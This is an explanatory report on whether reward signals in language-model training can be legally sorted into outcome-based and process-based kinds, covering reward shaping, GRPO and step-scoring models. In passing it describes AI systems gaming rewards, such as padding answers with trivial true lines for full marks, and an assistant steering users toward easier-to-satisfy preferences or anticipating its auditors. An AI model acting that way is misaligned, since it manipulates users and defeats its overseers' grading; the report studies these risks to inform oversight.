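# Classifying reward signals as outcome-based or process-based for compliance purposes

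## The two kinds of reward and why a rule might separate them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by grading its attempts at a task. A grader gives each attempt a number, called a reward signal, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make attempts with high numbers more likely. AI developers apply this method to language models, usually after the models have learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers can choose between two broad kinds of reward. An outcome-based reward grades the final result of an attempt, whatever steps led to it. A process-based reward grades individual steps, each on its own merits.

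Some researchers suspect that rewarding results trains a model to pursue them by means its developers neither foresaw nor wanted. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that the simplest remedy for many of the problems with advanced AI might be to train models only on processes, with an expert coaching the method and no reward for the final result. A lawmaker who wanted to make this a rule would need a test that sorts reward signals into the two classes and holds up against developers with good commercial reasons to have their signals classed as process-based.

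### A word problem in three steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, discuss a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model might write three lines:

1. 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
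2. 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days.
3. Final answer: 12.

The model produces this text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses the problem and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one using those probabilities. Viewed as a rule for choosing the next action, the model is called a policy. An episode is one complete attempt, from problem to final answer, and ends when the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

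A step has no fixed size. Uesato and colleagues count each line as one action, while *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) counts each token. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common practice of treating the whole response as a single action, so that the episode has one step. For a model that uses tools, a step can be a piece of reasoning followed by a web search, with the results then added to the text. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) trains such a model with one reward at the end, for an answer that matches the reference.

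This freedom already makes it hard for a rule to separate the two kinds of reward. If the whole response counts as one step, a grade for the response applies to both a step and the result. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) makes this point formally by defining a process reward model as a function that divides an attempt into pieces and assigns a number to each. Under that definition, a model that grades only whole attempts is a "trivial" process reward model, with one piece.

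Value and advantage describe how a reward at the end of an episode affects behaviour at the beginning. The value of a point in an episode is the expected final reward from there under the current policy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model solves the Tyrion problem in six attempts out of ten. The value at the start is then 0.6. The advantage of a step is the amount by which it raises or lowers the value. A correct first line might raise the value to 0.8, giving that line an advantage of +0.2. If the model wrote 3 + 2 = 5 instead, the value might drop to 0.1 rather than 0, because the model sometimes notices and corrects a slip. The advantage would then be −0.5.

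The credit horizon is how far ahead later rewards count in favour of an earlier action. Developers often set it with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The training algorithm then credits the action at step *t* with

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at that step. If the only reward is a 1 on Tyrion's third line, the first line receives a credit of 1 when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is one half, and nothing when γ is 0. Lambert notes that training on human feedback usually sets γ to 1. The horizon is a separate choice from the grading: a developer can have a teacher mark every line and still, with γ at 1, credit line one with the marks that lines two and three go on to earn.

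### The first definitions

The terms "process" and "outcome" came into use in 2022, largely through a post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organisation then building the research assistant Elicit. They described a spectrum from systems "built on human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps" to systems that a developer optimises end to end and supervises by their final results. They expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between. One of their examples is a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns which decisions look good in hindsight, while a process-based one imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight. An adviser in between also imitates decisions that people chose in foresight, but uses a *predicted* long-term metric to choose among those that look equally good.

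A lawyer would want to know whether that last adviser counts as outcome-based or process-based, but a spectrum has no dividing line. A system's architecture doesn't settle the question either. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of a non-trivial outcome-based design is MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its parts resembles a model of the world, but its developers trained all the parts jointly for expected reward, so a part's name may not describe what it does.

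Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave a definition better suited to experiments. Outcome-based approaches supervise the final result, while process-based approaches supervise each step, including the last. The two give different rewards when a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. On the Tyrion problem, for example, one of the team's models, trained only on final answers, arrived at 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". An outcome reward gives this attempt full credit, whereas a person marking line by line would have stopped at the second line.

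They also trained two kinds of automatic grader. For the outcome reward model (ORM), the training label on every line recorded whether the whole attempt had ended in the right answer. For the process reward model (PRM), the label recorded whether human annotators considered the lines so far correct. Both graders output a score after each line, so an inspector looking only at the format of the scores could not tell one from the other. They differ in label origin, meaning where the information in the reward came from. (How differently they behave is a matter of measurement, and the gap on this dataset was smaller than the names suggest.)

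Even the human labels were not purely about the steps. The annotators had the reference solution in front of them and were told to mark the first "major mistake", which could be either a line containing something false or a line that put the correct solution out of reach unless the model undid it. To identify the second kind, they had to judge where a step led. Uesato and colleagues observed that a person who rates intermediate steps may be evaluating the steps or may be deferring to how such steps turned out.

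Recent textbook definitions do not resolve this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 when a verifier accepts the final answer, and a process reward as a sum of scores, one for each intermediate step. These definitions specify what each score applies to but not where it comes from, so an outcome reward model's line-by-line scores fit the formula for a process reward.

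### Two meanings of "process-based"

The term "process-based" has a deeper ambiguity that cleaning up the formulas would not remove. It can mean that a human can understand the steps, or that the reward does not depend on what the steps bring about. People conflate the two meanings because both apply in the standard example of a teacher marking a pupil's working.

Stuhlmüller and Byun emphasize understanding. They want tasks broken into pieces that make sense independently, and less computation that nobody can interpret. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the other meaning most clearly. A system receives tasks of the form "produce a plan that looks good to humans", and its reward depends on whether people approve of the plan, rarely or never on how the plan works out. Karnofsky remarked that this idea is related to legibility but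 is not the same concept.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes first objects that the readable printouts come from unreadable thinking, so calling the arrangement process-based is "almost a shell game". After a long exchange with Karnofsky, he concludes that Karnofsky's version does not depend on the thinking being readable. A system could think unseen for five hours and then propose to send one email, and this would still count as process-based if the system had no internet access or human contact during those hours. Byrnes identifies three features that matter: the system thinks inside a sealed environment; auditors judge some of its proposals without carrying them out; and each judgement adjusts only what the system did since its previous proposal.

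Training can also be outcome-based when the model's steps are easy to read. For example, a model might solve word problems in plain English but receive a reward only for the final number.

Karnofsky's version excludes what this report calls consequence-dependent rewards, which use what happened after the action or what a simulation predicted would happen. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) introduce a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) that excludes real consequences from the reward. An overseer may hold a forecasting exercise, run a prediction market or spend thousands of hours studying what an action would probably do, but may not check what it did. They also rule out step rewards reverse-engineered from outcomes, which on its face excludes the ORM described above.

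Their version also has an unclear boundary. In the discussion beneath the post, a reader asked how the method would apply to a model operating a computer. The reply was to let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that appears after a click. This is sensible engineering, but the page is a consequence of the action, so a statute that forbade all consequence-dependent rewards would forbid this approach. The same discussion describes the refusal to pass rewards back to earlier steps as a "semi-orthogonal" matter, because a developer can use process-based feedback and still give early steps credit for later scores. Byrnes's third ingredient is a limit of this kind on the credit horizon, so a test based only on how a reward is computed would miss it.

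### Why outcome rewards might increase agency

The case for treating outcome rewards with suspicion is mostly about planning. When a reward at the end of an episode credits everything before it, training strengthens any early action that makes the reward more likely, whether or not anyone would have approved of it at the time. In the Tyrion problem, that action is writing down a 6. Uesato and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which an assistant optimised for total user satisfaction over many conversations may shift its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action separately, the assistant might still shift their preferences, but training would not credit its actions with the satisfaction that followed later.

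Farquhar and colleagues call this route to planning "foresight through optimisation". They contrast it with "foresight through reward", where a human overseer predicts which actions will prove useful and rewards those. The overseer can then expect the model to learn strategies that made sense to them. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post written as reasoning models were arriving, raises the broader worry that training on final results, unlike training to predict text, explicitly rewards planning ahead.

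Readers of that post raised good objections. One pointed out that developers were rewarding correct answers to questions, which is different from rewarding achievements in the world. Another saw no theoretical reason to think reinforcement learning is worse than other training, except that it works better. Byrnes, arguing from the opposite side, accepts that judging proposals before anyone acts on them stops training from gradually reinforcing unnoticed grabs for power. But if the system thinks for hours before each proposal, Byrnes argues, rewarding good proposals also rewards setting subgoals, inventing strategies and anticipating the auditor, all inside one "step". On this argument, a reward that ignores consequences can still train a capable planner if the steps are long enough. Experiments can test these predictions about training.

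Testing them requires a definition of agency. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) states that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and associates it with four characteristics: the system can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world directly, acts as if pursuing a particular objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds persistence, the accumulation of state and experience while a system runs.

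Several of these properties belong to the product that a company builds around a model. Direct effects on the world depend on the tools the product connects, and persistence depends largely on memory and how long the software keeps running. A rule about rewards can at most influence what training puts into the model, so it is more useful here to define agency narrowly, as the tendency to choose actions for their later effects in pursuit of a goal, over many steps. A model can have much more of it in one kind of task than in another.

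### What a definition has to do

A legal definition of outcome-based reward must meet three requirements. Developers must be able to apply it before training starts, using facts they have. Auditors must be able to check the classification afterwards from code, logs and labelling records. The definition must also cover the training that makes models more agentic and exclude other training, so that the rule doesn't burden developers needlessly.

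These demands conflict. The format of the reward, whether one number at the end or several along the way, is the easiest thing to audit, but a developer can change it by redrawing the steps or by having an ORM score each line. Label origin is harder to disguise in principle but also harder to inspect because, as Uesato and colleagues noted, the trained model depends on a wider data-production process that the code often does not fully describe. An auditor could read every line of a training program and still not know whether the annotators were judging steps or looking up answers. The credit horizon does appear in the code, but a single step may be very long, as in Byrnes's example of five hours of thinking.

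Four kinds of reward are the hardest to classify under any definition. Step-scoring models trained on outcome labels grade each step using information from final results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method, PRIME, that derives step rewards from outcome labels without separate annotation. A language-model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's work, can respond to the steps, the result or both, and the grade alone does not show which. Programs can check intermediate steps as well as final answers. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model finding a path through a network receives a penalty whenever it moves between two unconnected points, so the reward grades a single step but also depends on whether that step worked. In self-play, copies of a model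 set tasks for, compete with or grade one another, so one copy's reward may depend on what another does next, and it is unclear whether to call that a judgement or a consequence.

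## Mathematical results on when step rewards and outcome rewards are equivalent

A developer who knows only how attempts end can still reward a model at every step, for example by rewarding each step with the change in the model's chance of success. Suppose that chance is 0.5 at the start of an attempt, 0.8 after step one, 0.4 after step two, and 1 after step three, which produces a right answer. The steps then earn +0.3, −0.4 and +0.6. These sum to 0.5, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.5.

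If step three instead produces a wrong answer, the values are 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the step rewards are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.4. Their sum is −0.5, which is again the outcome reward, now 0, minus 0.5. Subtracting the same 0.5 from every attempt at the problem cannot change which attempts score higher. A model that maximises the sum of the step rewards therefore also maximises its chance of a right answer, although a log of the training run would show three rewards per attempt and a penalty for one step of a successful attempt.

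The general version takes one line. Write V(0), V(1), … for the values along an attempt of T steps, and let the last one, V(T), be the outcome reward R. Then

[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [R − V(T−1)] = R − V(0)

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel, making this a telescoping sum. They cancel even if they are wrong. If a faulty estimate put the value after step one at 0.1 instead of 0.8, the successful attempt would earn −0.4, +0.3 and +0.6, which still sum to 0.5. The last value must be the real outcome, and the first must not depend on anything the model does.

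Developers already use rewards of this kind. *OASES* (2026) describes a training method for models that answer questions by searching for information. After each search, the software measures how well the model could now answer the original question, and the improvement is the reward for that search. The paper describes these rewards as a redistribution of the total improvement, not an independent source of reward. Their sum matches the outcome reward only approximately, because it depends on the measurement after the last search rather than the grade for the final answer. The two should correlate but need not be equal.

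### Potential-based reward shaping

The identity is much older than language models. Reinforcement learning is slow when rewards are rare, so researchers have long added extra rewards to guide the learner, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) quotes an account of a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Because they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, the program learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

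Suppose each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To guide the learner, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so the learner can collect reward for ever by going back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, meaning each situation the learner can be in. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

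F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, so a move forward still gains 3 but a move back loses 3. Going back and forth now earns −2, as it did before the designer intervened. The theorem is that every optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original reward, and vice versa, whatever potential the designer chooses.

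In the proof, the terms of F telescope, so adding F lowers the expected total reward after any action in state s by exactly Φ(s). This amount is the same for every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions does not change. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy the learner might follow afterwards, and that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. F must use the same discount γ as the learner's sum of rewards. When γ is 1, every episode must eventually end, and the potential of the end state should be 0.

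Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any other kind of bonus may lead to worse policies unless more is known about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, this converse relies on an assumption about how states can follow one another, and later work extended the theorem to potentials that vary over time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes to a reward that leave optimal policies unchanged. A bonus outside the formula may therefore do no harm in a particular task, but a developer can't use the formula to show that.

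Shaping preserves which policy is optimal but can greatly change how training reaches it. In the 1999 experiments, potentials based on rough distance to the goal substantially reduced learning time. Klassen points out the limiting case, in which the potential equals the value of each state under the best possible policy. The best action in any state then has an expected reward of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. A learner that looked only one step ahead could therefore follow the best long-range plan by choosing the action with the highest expected reward each time. This is a difficulty for a rule that only limits the credit horizon, because the step rewards already contain the forecast that the learner would otherwise have to make.

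Some learning algorithms keep a table of estimated values and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial table already contains the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. A developer using such an algorithm could therefore delete every step reward from the reward code, put the same numbers into the starting estimates and get the same training. Language models are usually trained differently, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that an auditor can't always tell from the reward code whether step-level guidance is present.

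### Converting outcome data into step rewards

The shaping theorem assumes that the designer supplies the potential. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) assume only a fixed collection of past attempts, each with a single total reward. They ask how much a developer loses by having only these totals instead of the reward at each step.

In their conversion, the developer first splits the collection of attempts in half. On the first half, the developer fits a function that scores individual steps, so that the scores within each attempt add up as closely as possible to the attempt's total. The developer then uses this function to fill in step rewards for the second half, which can be used with any algorithm that requires step rewards.

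The fitted scores could be far too high on one step and far too low on the next, with the errors canceling in every total the developer has seen. A new policy might then combine steps differently and expose the errors. Jia and colleagues show why this can't happen on a large scale if many attempts pass through the same state by different routes. What follows a state doesn't depend on how the attempt reached it. If the errors before the state varied a lot between routes, the errors after it could not cancel all of them, and some fitted totals would not match the observed ones.

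The price appears in a bound on the error. For a new policy, the gap between its true expected reward and the expected reward according to the fitted scores is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(N/δ) / D )

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, D is the number of attempts in the data, N is the number of scoring functions considered and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, of how often the new policy takes a step to how often the policy that produced the data took it. Halving the error bound takes four times as many attempts. With the other terms fixed, doubling the length of the attempts takes eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. Jia and colleagues describe this as no significant statistical advantage for step-level data, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

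The result also holds for preference data, where a person sees two complete attempts and picks the better one, but the bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. A developer with enough comparisons of whole responses could therefore use them to produce step rewards.

It is doubtful how far this applies to language models. The favourable coverage term depends on different routes leading to the same state, as when different orders of moves lead to the same chess position. When a model writes text token by token, its state includes everything it has written so far, so each state can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then reduces to coverage of whole attempts. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 particular choices, it is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely to produce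 the complete sequence, and the bound calls for about a million times as much data as it would with perfect coverage.

The theorem also covers only data that the developer collected beforehand. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that gather their own data during training, which is closer to how developers train reasoning models. It gives an algorithm that learns from total rewards alone under certain conditions, but it identifies a fundamental separation between outcome and step-level feedback. Step-level information can be useful in itself when the learner has to decide what to try next.

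### Advantages and raw values

Jia and colleagues prove a second result, on which number to use as the reward when a developer can run the model from the middle of an attempt and see how it ends. The developer can use such runs to estimate the value at each point, as many published step-scoring methods do.

One candidate for the step reward is the action value, Q, which is the expected final reward after a given action. The other is the advantage, which is Q minus the expected final reward before the action. Both come from the same runs and their code differs by one subtraction, but they train different behaviour.

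The proof uses a small example in which a learner first goes left or right, with no reward for this move. It then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 if it went left, or between 2/3 and 1/2 if it went right. The best plan is to go left and take the 1. The developer estimates values using a poor policy that goes left first and takes the smaller reward on either side. Under that policy, the action value is 0 for going left and 1/2 for going right.

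| Plan | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better option | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better option | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With action values as rewards, the learner goes right because that earns 7/6 rather than 1, and it loses a third of the achievable reward. Action values count the expected reward on the right twice, once when the learner turns right and again when it collects. The advantage avoids this double counting by subtracting the reward the learner already expected before acting.

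The same double counting affects the three-step attempt at the start of this section. Rewarding the raw values gives a total of 0.8 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.2. If the model added a pointless line after step one that left its chances at 0.8, the total would rise to 3.0, whereas a reward based on changes in value would give that line nothing.

Using advantages as step rewards avoids the problem for any reference policy. Jia and colleagues show that a new policy's expected total advantage, measured against any reference policy, equals its expected outcome reward minus the reference policy's. The reference policy's expected outcome reward is a constant, as V(0) was in the telescoping sum. So a developer can compute advantages from a weak model, as in the table, and the best plan under those step rewards is still the best for the outcome.

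Rewarding steps can still train a model to maximise the outcome. An exact advantage has the form of a step reward, but maximising the sum of advantages means maximising the outcome. A regulator who approved such a reward because it grades steps would have approved outcome-based training.

### Step rewards inside GRPO

The equivalence can also appear without anyone constructing step rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training language models to reason. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses and a grader gives each response one outcome reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

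(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the response receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. This procedure does not appear to distinguish one step from another.

Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO with outcome rewards implicitly assigns step-level rewards when responses in a group share opening tokens. Their example has six responses with rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The third, fourth and fifth begin with the same three tokens and then diverge. The group mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.38, so these three responses have advantages of +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11, respectively. All three advantages apply to the shared tokens, and they sum to about −0.66.

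The shared opening can also be treated as a step, with a reward equal to the average outcome of the responses that begin with it, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33. Subtracting the group mean of 0.42 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the step an advantage of −0.22. Three responses contain the step, so the total push is again −0.66. The theorem shows that the two totals match for every shared opening in every group. GRPO with outcome rewards has the same objective as an algorithm that splits the responses wherever they diverge and rewards each piece with the average outcome of the responses that contain it. That average estimates the value at the end of the piece from several sampled continuations.

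The hidden step rewards can affect what a model learns. In the example, the third response has the highest reward of the six, yet training makes its opening less likely because the two other responses that share the opening did badly. Sullivan and Koller tested for this effect in GPT-2-small, an old and small language model, on a task of four left-or-right choices. One path earned 1, the other paths with the same first move earned −1, and all the rest earned 0.7. By the end of training, models trained with ordinary GRPO had stopped taking the best path. Models trained with a modified version, which divides the weight of each shared piece by the number of responses that share it, took the best path about 75% of the time.

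The proof is exact under two assumptions. The training objective must average over all the tokens in the group, as common training software does, instead of averaging within each response first. The algorithm must also update the model only once on each batch of responses, because with more updates GRPO's limits on the size of a change take effect.

The theorem would be trivially true if no responses shared an opening. To check whether they do, Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and examined the groups of responses. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six had no step structure, and none of 1,100 groups of 36 did. This condition is easy to meet, because it is enough for two responses to share one more word than the others. The proportion of each response that lies inside a shared piece is more informative, and it rose sharply as the model's accuracy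 levelled off and its responses became more alike. The experiments used one dataset and small models, so a large training run could have a different amount of structure.

The theorem makes a rule based on the format of the reward almost useless. A developer could rewrite a GRPO program to compute the average outcome for each shared piece, store these numbers as step rewards and train on them, and the updates would be the same as before. Under Sullivan and Koller's broad definition of a process reward model, the original program would already qualify. Neither version trains models on the quality of their reasoning, because every number still comes from final results. If a response reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, it raises the score of each piece of bad reasoning it contains.

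### A condition for any step reward

The results on telescoping and GRPO concern step rewards that a developer computes from outcomes. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) study when a model that maximises step rewards, whatever their source, will also maximise the outcome.

Wu and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point under consideration, every action that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome. An action is best for the step rewards if it leads to the highest total of step rewards from that point on, discounted if the training discounts them. It is best for the outcome if it leads to the best outcome. Both definitions assume that the model then continues as well as possible by the same measure.

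If the condition holds, a policy that picks only actions that are best for the step rewards is also picking actions that are best for the outcome. If it fails somewhere, some action there is best for the step rewards but not for the outcome, and the policy may choose it. This can happen when two actions tie on total step rewards but only one is best for the outcome. The step rewards then give the policy no reason to prefer that one.

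Under the proposition, equivalence requires only that the total of the step rewards from each point onwards be highest for the best actions. The step rewards needn't equal the outcome or sum to it, and a single step may have a misleading score if later scores make up for it. Potential-based shaping meets this condition exactly, but approximate totals can also be enough. If every inferior action has at least 0.2 less chance of success than the best one, step rewards still pick the best action when their totals are everywhere less than 0.1 away from the true chances.

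Step rewards that depend only on the latest event can easily favor the wrong action. Suppose a model is diagnosing a fault, and two different histories end with the same test result. The model should run another test after one history and give an answer after the other. If the step rewards give each option the same total in both cases, the same option scores highest in both, and it is wrong in one of them.

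The condition is impractical as a legal test for most real training because checking it requires knowing which actions are best for the outcome, and a developer who knew that would have little need to train a model. Wu and colleagues could check it because they built small tasks with computable solutions. They caution that their results do not show robustness to arbitrary errors in step rewards or to graders that are trained models. The test would also put some quite different rewards in the same class, since a teacher's marks and a sum of advantages could both pass.

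### Where the equivalence breaks down

Defenders of the distinction between process and outcome can rightly reply that the theorems describe optimal policies under idealised rewards, and that developers never have either.

Errors in intermediate values cancel, as the faulty 0.1 did, but an error in the final value doesn't. If a trained grader supplies the last score in place of the true outcome, the step rewards sum to the grader's last score minus its first. The model then learns to raise the grader's score for the finished attempt, which may or may not mean getting the answer right. If a developer instead fits a model to the advantages directly, its errors on different steps may not cancel. The guarantee that Jia and colleagues give for this case allows a loss that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

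Small adjustments to the rewards can also break the telescoping. If a developer rewards progress but ignores setbacks, the successful attempt in the opening example earns 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the failed one earns 0.3. A model whose chances went from 0.4 to 0.8 and back several times would earn 0.4 on each rise and lose nothing on each fall, like the bicycle riding in circles. Another common adjustment is to subtract the average step score from every score. *PRPO* (2026) argues that this is unsafe if the developer uses step rewards without an outcome reward, even when the step rewards are perfect estimates, because the fluctuating scores send conflicting signals and training can collapse.

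The equivalence also depends on the credit horizon, which is how far ahead the learner counts rewards. In the left-or-right example, advantages led to the best plan only because the learner added up both steps. A learner that considered only the first reward would compare 0 for left with 1/2 for right, go right and end with 2/3. Only the ideal potential, computed from the best policy, makes one-step learning safe. When Wu and colleagues varied the discount factor on their tasks, the last violations of their condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. A developer who pairs imperfect step rewards with a short horizon is therefore doing something different from outcome-based training, and the theorems don't justify treating the two alike.

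The largest exception is a human judgement of whether a step is correct. In the mask problem, a marker might give 1 for each true line and 0 for each false one. A three-line solution with no false lines scores 3, while one with a single false line that still arrives at 12 scores 2. Both have the same outcome, so their totals would have to be equal if the marks were equivalent to the outcome minus a constant, and no constant makes them equal. A solution with two true lines and a wrong final answer also scores 2, even though its outcome is different.

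Jia and colleagues avoid this case by assumption. They define the total reward of an attempt as the sum of its true step rewards, so the step rewards can't contain anything that the total lacks. They mention that step-level feedback can catch an attempt that goes wrong in the middle and still reaches the correct answer, but their theorem doesn't cover a marker who cares about that mistake for its own sake.

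Recent training methods use this extra information. *HaPRL* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images by zooming in on parts of them. The method gives wrong answers no reward and ranks the correct ones by how well the model gathered evidence, which separates grounded answers from lucky ones. If all the attempts in a group are correct, an outcome reward provides no training signal, because no attempt scores above average, but the ranking still provides one. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that bonuses for good steps in wrong solutions will train a model to write fluent but incorrect reasoning. It shifts the bonuses among wrong solutions so that they average zero.

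Rewarding steps for correctness can still lead to the same optimum as an outcome reward. If true lines are the only reliable way to a right answer, a perfect solution may score highest under both rewards. But a useless response may tie with it on correctness. A model rewarded for the fraction of its lines that are true could write "6 = 6" until it runs out of space and get full marks without ever counting Tyrion's masks. Such a tie violates the condition of Wu and colleagues, which is why markers usually also check whether a step helps.

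Step rewards come closer to being equivalent to outcome rewards when annotators judge where each line of a solution leads. The annotators who worked for Uesato and colleagues were roughly estimating a line's value when they made this judgement. If the instructions had asked only how likely the solution was to end well, and the developer had rewarded the change in that estimate from one line to the next, the rewards would have added up to the last estimate minus the first. With the true result in place of the last estimate, the total would have been an outcome reward minus a constant, even though a person had read and graded every line.

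## What step-scoring models trained on outcome labels measure

A person who labels steps has to read every line. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. A program can check the final answers to the same problems with almost no human effort. Developers have therefore looked for ways to train step-scoring models from final answers alone, and they usually call these models process reward models too.

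Rewarding each step by the exact change in value is equivalent to using an outcome reward, but a trained scorer never computes that change exactly. It may predict whether the final answer will be correct, check whether the step itself is correct, or do some of both, and only measurement can show which.

### Counting how often a step leads to a right answer

The oldest of these methods is Monte Carlo labelling, and its best-known version is Math-Shepherd (2024). Software cuts a solution off after a given line, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many endings reach the right answer. If the model finishes the Tyrion problem eight times after "3 × 2 = 6" and gets the right answer, 12, seven times, the line's "soft" label is 7/8. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise. A new model then learns to predict these labels from the text of the solution.

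A soft label estimates the value of a point in the solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) calls the target a success probability and warns that a second round of completions could produce a different count.

A hard label also depends on whether the model's completions succeed, though it looks more like a judgement of correctness. The model that wrote 3 + 2 = 5 still recovered one time in ten. The chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, so this false line will more often than not get the label "correct". The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems. If the model can finish from a true line only one time in twenty, all eight completions fail 66% of the time, and the true line gets the label "wrong". A stronger completing model would change both labels even though the solution stayed the same. The survey *Reward Modeling for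 Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that correctness concerns the steps already written while value concerns what will follow, and that the two could be unrelated.

Monte Carlo labels are consequence-dependent because the software completes the solution several times from each step and records each outcome. This takes a lot of computation. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 extra completions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, put the total computation at 38.8 times that of training an ordinary outcome reward model.

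### Step scores from a ratio of two language models

Yuan and colleagues' own method needs no completions. It starts with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. The other trains on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, and the score of a solution is

r = β × log (trained model's probability of the solution / reference's probability of the solution)

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. Training raises this score for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Up to this point the model is an outcome reward model, with one label and one score for each solution.

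A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score has one term for each token, and adding the terms within a line gives a score for that line. If the trained model is twice as likely as the reference to write line one and half as likely to write line two, the lines score about +0.035 and −0.035. The researchers call this an implicit process reward model because the score for the whole text already contains the step scores.

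They prove that the running total after any line is a kind of expected final score. Take the ratio for a complete solution and average it over all the ways the reference might finish from that line. In each term of the average, the reference's probability of the ending cancels against the same probability in the ratio's denominator. What remains is the ratio for the part already written, multiplied by the trained model's probability of that ending. The trained model's probabilities for all possible endings add up to 1, so the average is just the ratio for the part already written. In terms of scores,

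running total = β × log (average of e^(r/β) over the reference's endings)

This exponential average lies between the ordinary average of the final scores and their maximum. It approaches the ordinary average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate the ordinary average, and hard labels estimate the maximum.

The algebra holds for any two language models that can write the same texts, trained or not, so it guarantees only that the running total forecasts the model's own final score. Training determines whether that score has anything to do with right answers. The line scores are differences between successive running totals, so they add up to the final score, as advantages do.

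Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Ordinary reward models learn from a score at the last token, and their scores in the middle of an answer are close to noise. Several of them performed no better than chance at picking the better of two half-finished answers. Nikulkov added training terms that pull each intermediate score towards the next score and towards the final one, and the largest model then picked correctly 88.9% of the time.

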